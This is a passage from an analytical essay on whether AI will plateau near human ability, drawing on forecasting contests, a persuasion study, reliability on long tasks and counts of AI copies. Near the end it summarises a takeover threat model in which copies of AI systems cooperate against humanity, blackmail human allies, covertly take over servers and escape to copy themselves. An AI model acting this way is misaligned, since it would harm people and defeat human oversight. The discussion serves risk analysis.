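But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. In a set of football matches, the home team might look 60 per cent likely to win to anyone who knows only the two teams' records. Someone who also knows about injuries might be able to divide the matches into two equal groups, with a 90 per cent chance of a home win in one and 30 per cent in the other. That forecaster's average score would be 0.15 rather than 0.24. So a system that has read far more than a person may be able to reduce error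 that the person could not.

### Forecasting: level with people, so far

Early claims that AI had matched the best forecasters mostly relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI Forecasting in 2026* treats these claims as inconclusive, because information about the answers can leak into such tests. Better tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet.

From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best of 173 bots, which are programs built on language models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the organisers chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on 99 new ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

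The professionals won by 1.25 points a question, a lead so small that it could easily be luck. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened, so a gap of 1.25 means that when the professionals gave the right answer a 60 per cent chance, the bots typically gave it about 59. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, or 60 per cent against 49. Individual professionals still took nine of the top ten places. The contest is close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind because it involved a team of trained people, although the questions also covered topics such as petrol prices and Tesla's deliveries.

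In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result from ForecastBench, its test comparing AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. The institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than outperformance, and that the comparison relied on extrapolation because it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

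In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the 2024 forecasters in the comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do their best work in teams. The company has an obvious interest, but the objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams, so ForecastBench doesn't test the strongest form of that prediction.

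Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows how likely bettors think an event is. One model's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, at least 442 of them did worse than the price they had received, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market price may already be near the limit of what anyone can know, or these two forecasters may both have relied on it. The result gives no sign that AI is moving far ahead.

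On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. People had taken the first two places in the spring, and forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15 per cent. But a single tournament involves a lot of luck, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and all the questions were about events no more than about four months ahead.

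AI systems seem to have caught up with human forecasters mainly by doing more research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents. He still thinks AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but he now believes judgment matters less than he used to think, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

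### How far above people is the limit?

Reaching the human level doesn't show whether AI will stop there. Scott Alexander raised this question in July in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, where he called forecasting a "great test case" for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then levels off, they may also be right about persuasion and research. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

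Daniel Reeves disagreed in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He and his colleagues had compared prediction markets with simpler methods of predicting American football, baseball and the box-office revenue of Hollywood films. The markets did only slightly better than a poll or a very simple statistical model. Reeves concluded that most things people want to predict are like next month's weather, and that AI will become only slightly better than the best people at predicting them.

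Yet Reeves expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things". He regards forecasting as the exception, and mathematics and programming as signs of what is coming in other fields. He compares using forecasting as the test to arguing that superintelligence won't matter because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. This is a strong argument against generalising from forecasting, because the amount of irreducible error depends on the task. A limit just above human performance in one field gives little reason to expect a similar limit in another.

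Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide to other events because its organisers want it to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Coin-flip guesses score 0.25 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. In the sports data, prediction markets improved on that by about 0.04, to about 0.21. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, improved on it by 0.13, to about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.12 better forecasting could remove.

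Reeves and his colleagues anticipated the objection about sport by looking separately at football games between strong and weak teams, where the markets' advantage over simple models was still small. Alexander thinks the Metaculus figures matter more, and they show that people have removed much more uncertainty from geopolitics than the sports results would suggest.

To estimate how far AI might still go, he made three guesses on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100:

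- If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it tops out at 56.
- If it improves on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65.
- If people are as far from perfect forecasting as chess champions are from the best machine play, it reaches 85.

He then imagined a market that gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that will happen. On average, AI systems at these levels would give it 54, 56 and 62 per cent. For well-calibrated forecasts, this would lower the Brier score on such questions from 0.25 to 0.23 at the lowest level and 0.19 at the highest. Alexander admits that the estimates are rough, and puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people. But by his figures the gain per question is modest, so he and Reeves disagree less about a single forecast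 than their words suggest.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that chaos would stop AI just as it stops people. The reply was that forecasters can't predict the weather six months ahead, but they can predict it six days ahead, and much better than they could in 1990. Chaos does limit prediction, but that doesn't show people have reached the limit.

Evidence from forecasting so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since no published comparison shows AI meaningfully outperforming a team of trained people on geopolitical questions. This support is fragile, though, because the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in a year, and we would also see near-parity if they were about to overtake people.

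The tournaments also leave out the forecasts a planner needs most, which are about how a certain action would change the chance of an outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at this. Nobody has properly tested AI forecasts over decades either, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers.

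### Persuasion: ahead of experts, at low stakes

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured the change against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

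| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching produced no statistically clear improvement. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual human performance across the debates and the public's conversations, and none was above the AI average.

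A further test suggests that the AI systems were more persuasive because they wrote more, and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, whether or not the claims were accurate. The debaters might be faster elsewhere, since the experiment's rules kept them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply.

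In this experiment, champions with years of practice moved people only 3.6 points further than random members of the public did, but the AI systems moved them nearly 5 points further than the champions did. The human scores were close together partly because everyone faced the same limit on typing speed, so the small differences between them were not good evidence of a ceiling on persuasion. In other fields where the best human performers seem to be bunched near a maximum, they may also be held back by human limits that wouldn't apply to an AI.

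However, an AI working at human speed did no better than the coached debaters. It made more arguments than they did, but its arguments were not obviously better. This gives little support to the idea that superhuman persuasion would come from a uniquely deep understanding of the human mind.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a human canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

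This does not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People give up almost nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already discussed an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They considered such tests inadequate because people often donate voluntarily. A £1 gift is an even smaller sacrifice. A real test would have to measure whether an AI can persuade people to hand over their savings or break their employer's security rules more often than a skilled fraudster can, and any ethics committee is unlikely to approve the most informative version.

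The experiment contradicts the broader idea behind the prediction, that people are already near the limit of persuasion. The result clearly supports those who expect room to improve on human performance in text persuasion between strangers, but it doesn't support either side on persuasion against self-interest.

Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Lasting influence might require repeated conversations, which the researchers did not test.

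### Mathematics had plenty of room

Thinking is the bottleneck in mathematics, so Grace's classification would predict a lot of room to improve on human performance. In AGI Friday, Reeves describes the newest models as "shooting past the best humans" at much of mathematics and programming.

New results are better evidence that AI can surpass people than a high score on a mathematics test. The score alone can't prove it, because whoever set the problems already knows the answers. The forecaster at Telling the Future used to think language models were poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he says he changed his mind because AI has solved important open problems in mathematics.

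Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that, earlier in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alexander lists the figure among the forecasts that underestimated AI.

Mathematics counts against the general claim that people are close to the limit, and it supports Reeves's view that forecasting is the unusual case. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allowed for exceptions such as chess and never listed mathematics among the fields where people are close to the limit. But chess matters to few people outside the game, while engineers and programmers use mathematics every day, and each exception that widely used makes it harder to argue that the exceptions are few.

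## Does a small advantage in ability give only a small advantage in results?

Even where people are close to the best possible performance, an AI system that does slightly better might gain a great deal. The argument from diminishing returns depends on slightly better performance bringing only slightly more power over events. Gwern thinks this is the argument's weakest economic assumption, because many contests give the whole prize to whoever is ahead, repetition makes a small edge more reliable, and some gains compound.

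### Contests, repetition and compounding

A small advantage in ability can give a large advantage in results. Noah Lyles won gold in the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics by five thousandths of a second, running about 0.05 per cent faster than Kishane Thompson. Markets can work in the same way. If a program costs almost nothing to copy, every customer can have the best one, so a slightly better product may take most of the sales. A social network becomes more useful as people join it, so an early lead attracts more users and grows.

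Thompson might well have won a rerun, though. When the winner takes the whole prize, a tiny difference in performance makes a large difference in results, but a difference that small may be due more to luck than to ability.

Repeated contests leave less to luck. Gwern's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, a leading program of 2016 with a rating of 3358. Under the Elo formula, the gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that is treated as a 94 per cent chance of winning, Carlsen wins about one game in 17. To win a best-of-five match he needs at least three games, and his chance of that is:

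10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002

So Komodo wins about 99.8 per cent of matches and loses one in 500.

This is an approximation, because a draw counts as half a point. Komodo would also score 0.94 per game if it won 88 per cent of the games and drew the rest. Carlsen could then never win a match, and he would tie one only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. The two ratings also come from separate lists, one for people and one for programs, so the gap between them is rough.

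Komodo's advantage was already large in a single game. Repetition does more for a player who wins only 55 per cent of games:

| Length of match | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|
| 1 game | 55% |
| Best of 5 | 59% |
| Best of 101 | 84% |
| Best of 1,001 | 99.9% |

An investor who makes thousands of small, unrelated bets is near the bottom of this table, and a general who fights one decisive battle is at the top.

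A small advantage can lead to a large difference in results when gains compound, because each gain helps to produce the next. Gwern points out that an extra 1 per cent a year is worth a fortune to an investor. Starting from the same sum, a fund that grows by 6 per cent a year is a third larger after 30 years than one that grows by 5 per cent, and more than two and a half times as large after a century. Small advantages also multiply when a result depends on several qualities together, as scientific output may depend on motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone who is 10 per cent better on each of seven such factors produces almost twice as much.

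Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would be lethal, wrote *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* as a parable about people who think that differences in skill stop mattering near the top. In it, a small-town chess player called Mr Humman believes he has reached a "top tier" where everyone knows the important lessons. He reasons that a professional who has played three times as many games may be only 10 per cent better at a given tactic. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master, but he loses and never understands why.

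Humman could be right about the 10 per cent and still lose nearly every game, because a slightly better choice at each of forty moves adds up. But chess suits Yudkowsky's point unusually well, because it has no dice or hidden information. Even the master in the story tells Humman that the world is much wider than chess, and that Humman must know many things outside chess that the master doesn't.

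### Long tasks and small error rates

Suppose an AI system completes each step of a task with probability p, its errors are independent, and it can't recover from any of them. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The longest task it can finish with probability s therefore has this many steps:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
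| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. If the feasible length doubles every year, the error rate per step halves every year, so the score on single steps rises from 99 to 99.5 and then to 99.75 per cent. The yearly gains in score shrink even though the feasible length keeps doubling.

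They then tested how far language models follow the formula. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, it had to look up one word, add its number to a running total and report the result. The researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, so a model could fail only by making a mistake in carrying out the plan.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained network), made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking, but they compared at most four sizes of any model.

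The errors were not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the record of the conversation got longer. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long, correct history, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer.

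A final test measured the largest number of additions that each model could do in one go with at least 80 per cent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.8 per cent reliability per step. The best and worst of the three would then differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in reliability per step, although the best managed about 18 times as many additions.

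Adding up numbers is an artificial task that a spreadsheet does perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that getting better at it is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real-world tasks. Under their scoring, a single mistake also fails the whole task, while a careful worker notices and corrects many mistakes. A system that errs on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1 per cent and corrects none, so learning to check its work could let it complete tasks ten times as long.

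### What METR's time horizons show

METR's measurements come closer to real work. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The tasks are mostly in software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long an expert takes on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures.

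Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a system has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, its half-life. Its 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of its 50 per cent horizon. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 4 rather than the predicted 3, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the ratio at between 4 and 6 for the models it covered.

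Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fits a constant failure rate much worse. On METR's older set of tasks, it had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of nearly 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant failure rate and the same 50 per cent horizon, it would have failed on 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks. It failed on 20 per cent, about three times as many.

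Part of the gap may be noise. METR had few long tasks, and its 95 per cent interval for the longer horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty. At the bottom of that range, the ratio between the two horizons would be about 4. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, got better predictions from METR's newer data by fitting curves with the same slope to every AI system. Such curves give every system the same ratio, so an unusual ratio for one model may be due to which tasks were used. They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a small change in success rate can greatly change an 80 per cent horizon in that range.

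But the earlier models also had ratios above 3, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. One possible explanation is that a system becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord adopted this view in place of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another researcher fitted declining rates to every model. He admitted that Opus 4.5 still puzzled him.

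Tasks of the same length may also differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote to his earlier paper. Suppose a system has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but across all the tasks its 50 per cent horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 20, a ratio of nearly 5. The hard tasks lower its overall success rate at short lengths, and the easy ones raise it at long lengths.

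Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations, however precisely METR measures it. Repeated runs give more information, because if some tasks are harder for a system than others of the same length, it will tend to pass or fail the same ones each time. Zhao notes that 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

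Zhao found no evidence in those runs that failure rates fall during a task. For five leading models on the older tasks, including Opus 4.5, the analysis suggests that they rise. This is far from settled, because the analysis relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and on the newer tasks the result disappears when only tasks that METR timed people doing are included. Difficulty might also grow faster than the time a person needs, which would produce the same pattern. To find out, someone would have to test AI systems on the same realistic task at several lengths.

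Whatever the explanation, the simple formula can't predict a system's success rate at one task length from its success rate at another. The error is worst at high reliability. Ord compared two curves that fit the data about equally well and found that one gives a 99 per cent horizon (the length of task a system completes 99 per cent of the time) twenty times as long as the other. A system that completes half of all five-hour tasks may therefore be unsuitable for a plan that any single failure would ruin.

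The evidence better supports the broader claim that small gains in reliability make much longer tasks feasible. In METR's original paper, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons both doubled about every seven months. But they don't always rise together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent, while its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as that of older models.

### Why clever people do not rule the world

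If a small advantage in ability always led to a large advantage in results, the cleverest people should hold most of the power. Grace thinks the evidence suggests they don't. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not very influential. Many people who become rich or famous through mental ability, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it to an audience rather than by making better decisions.

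Newer research supports her on income. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but the average score stopped rising above about €60,000 a year. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. This suggests that something other than ability decides who gets the very best-paid jobs, though it doesn't show that extra ability is useless to a high earner.

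Gwern interprets the same kind of evidence differently. People differ little in absolute terms; most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, for example. Yet he thinks these differences do much to determine who becomes rich or does important research, because the benefits of intelligence accumulate over a lifetime while luck averages out. Grace's range comes to between $240,000 and $740,000 over a forty-year career. That is a substantial reward, but it doesn't give the person who earns it control over anyone else, which is what the argument about AI concerns.

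Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and Grace knows of no reason to expect intelligence to outweigh them in the long run. A calculation supports her caution. A clever investor who starts with a thousandth of a rival's wealth and earns 6 per cent a year to the rival's 5 would take about 730 years to catch up. AI systems might start with even less, since they might own no property, have no vote and earn no wages, and people might distrust them.

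Grace argues that people vary widely in ability, in response to the objection that they are too similar for us to learn from human society what a real advantage would do. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while she estimates the gap between amateur play and random moves at between 400 and 2,800 points.

That is a good answer about chess, but her other evidence is weaker than it looks. Most clever people have never tried to rule anyone, and the ambitious ones live under laws and constitutions that stop success in one field from turning into power over everything else. Her observation that elephants have not defeated gnats is also weak evidence, because the two hardly compete. The human evidence is best read as showing how well money, allies and institutions can contain a moderate advantage in intelligence. An AI system would face the same obstacles only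 if those institutions were effective against it too.

Rivals also adapt. Grace describes how this might look if AI had little room to improve on people, though she doesn't expect that. Customers would soon grow more resistant to much better advertising, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers, until the balance was roughly what it had been before. An investor's edge shrinks as others copy the method and as the fund grows so large that its own trades move prices. But rivals can adapt only if they have some way to catch up. Grandmasters have studied with chess programs for decades and learned a great deal from them, yet none can beat a top program in a match.

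### When a small edge grows

The value of an edge depends heavily on what happens after a loss. Suppose one side wins each round with a probability of 94 per cent, as in the simplified match between Komodo and Carlsen:

| What it must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Win one round | 94% |
| Win at least three of five | 99.8% |
| Win all five | 73% |
| Win all twenty | 29% |

Repetition favors a side that can survive occasional losses over one that can't. If people would shut an AI system down the first time they caught it trying to seize control, it would have to get through every step that might expose it, and even a large advantage at each step may not be enough. A defender is at a similar disadvantage when it must stop every attack by an enemy who can easily keep trying. A bank with excellent security faces this problem if thieves can attack it a thousand times a day without getting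 caught.

A small advantage in ability leads to a larger advantage in results when the winner takes everything, when the more able side can survive losses and compete many times, or when it can reinvest its gains before rivals copy its method. The advantage makes little or no difference when one chance event decides the outcome, when rivals can buy the same tools, or when a single failure ends the attempt.

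A large gap in starting resources can delay the effect of an advantage for centuries, but only if growth is slow. The investor who started with a thousandth of the rival's wealth needs about 730 years to catch up with an advantage of one percentage point. An investor who started with the same amount but could double it every year would catch up in less than eleven years.

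## What could human-level systems do by running faster and in greater numbers?

Even if AI systems never become better thinkers than skilled professionals, their owners could still run more copies of them and run each copy faster. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, but owners can add another copy of a trained model whenever they have spare chips.

Holden Karnofsky considers this a stronger basis for worry than superintelligence. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said the whole case for extreme concern can be made assuming AI never becomes smarter than a human. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, offered the point as an answer to people who think being smarter brings sharply declining returns. Karnofsky imagined AI copies as capable as the most capable humans, a higher standard than the remote worker in his original 2022 argument.

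### A population of 300 million

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes depends on systems costing much more to develop than to run. Microsoft spent a fortune developing Windows, but running it on one more computer costs very little. If training the first human-level system takes an enormous number of chips, its owner can use those chips to run copies once training ends.

Karnofsky gives the figures in his footnotes. He adapted them from a report on "biological anchors" by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much compute transformative AI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and use 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The training compute would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year.

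That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, but only about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky called it a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thought this could quickly lead to a population of billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

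He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the copies cooperate against humanity. They would need computers that people couldn't shut down. They might pay or blackmail human allies to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. They could then make money, design weapons and break into other systems. Karnofsky compared them to a vast and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

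Running only a few copies might not prevent this. If chips were plentiful and human-level systems rare, a single system that escaped could rent computing power, copy itself and earn enough to rent more. Karnofsky compares this situation to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", an image he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman.

His two numbers are guesses. He puts the compute needed to run a copy at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the compute needed for training at ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Karnofsky says that her central assumptions would give even more copies, but later. At 2021 prices of roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP, the training run would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. Running 300 million copies for a year would use the same amount of compute, at about $32,000 a copy. That is cheap for a worker that can run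 around the clock, but the owner would have to find useful work for all of them.

### The same sum for a language model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words averaging about three-quarters of a word. To produce one token, a model needs about 2 FLOP for each of its parameters. To learn from one token it needs about 6, because training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. The model's size therefore cancels out:

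tokens the training compute could produce = (6 × parameters × training tokens) / (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The compute for a training run of that length could instead generate 45 trillion tokens. If a worker processes 10 tokens a second, this is enough for 4.5 trillion seconds of work, or about 140,000 years of a copy working nonstop. That equals about 625,000 human working years of 2,000 hours each.

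This calculation is only an illustration, since Llama 3 was not a human-level system and nobody knows how much training one would need. But the result is less than a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's, because he assumes that the first human-level system will need an enormous amount of training. His figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy implies a model with 5 trillion parameters, if it processes 10 tokens a second. Spending 10³⁰ FLOP on training a model of that size means using about 33 quadrillion tokens, some 2,200 times as many as Llama 3 had. If the first human-level system learns more efficiently, it will take less compute to train, and its training chips alone will be able to run fewer copies.

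*Counting AGIs*, a post from late 2024, collects several other estimates. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing 10 tokens a second. The illustration above gives a similar number, about 520,000 copies if the training run lasted 100 days. Davidson expected 3 million copies for a successor with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. The formula also gives a tenfold rise, all of it from the extra data.

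The illustrative figure depends heavily on the assumed pace of a human worker. Davidson chose 10 tokens a second as a generous allowance for everything a person thinks, says and writes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the figure.

| Assumption | Years of continuous work |
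|---|---|
| 15 trillion training tokens, 10 tokens a second | 140,000 |
| 100 tokens a minute are enough | 860,000 |
| Ten times as many training tokens | 1.4 million |
| Ten times as many chips available afterwards | 1.4 million |
| 100 times as much reasoning for each task | 1,400 |

The last row comes from Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Ord observes that developers now get better results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If a model reaches the human level only by using 100 times as much compute on each task, its owner can at first use it for only 1 per cent as many tasks. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. Researchers and governments would then have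 some time to study these systems before they became common.

This is a good objection to the idea that the number of AI systems would surge on the day training ends. The objection weakens over time, because the price of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly. A system that costs more than a person when it first appears may cost far less a few years later.

### How many workers could today's chips run?

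A company can use many more chips than it needed for one training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI's models processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. It based this on ChatGPT's traffic and the chips OpenAI used to run models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s.

Estimating how many workers those tokens equal is harder. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the daily traffic by that figure gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the same traffic would replace only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

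These count as workers only on tasks the models can already do, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people. But on the tasks the model could do, it cost $1 to $10 for work that would cost $50 to $100 in an engineer's wages.

The world's chips could do far more work than OpenAI's alone. *Compute as People* estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks the models can do. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by 2026, and OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 was only a little over a tenth. At the rate in *Compute as People*, those 20 million chips could do the work of 40 million people at once. Because chips run all week and people work about 40 hours of it, that is equivalent to roughly 170 million full-time workers. Using the ratio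 of workers to chips in the estimate for OpenAI would instead give about 290 million people working eight hours a day, or the output of nearly 100 million copies running day and night.

Karnofsky's 300 million copies also run day and night. All the AI chips in the world today could therefore support only about 40 to 100 million such copies, at most about a third of his figure, even if models were human-level at everything and the chips did nothing else. No single developer has close to that many chips. If the number of chips doubled every year, then after another four or five years the copies could do as much work as the 5 billion people of working age. Better software would shorten that time, and a shortage of power or money would lengthen it.

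A war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, could stop the growth. *Counting AGIs* calls a long halt near the human level an "AI coldsnap" and suggests several causes, including a technical plateau, a government ban and a collapse in chip supplies. If the systems stopped improving, their effect on society would depend mainly on how many copies the existing chips could run. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like nearly doubling the US full-time workforce, while a few thousand would change very little.

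Actual research teams of AI agents have been much smaller. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the copies proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week.

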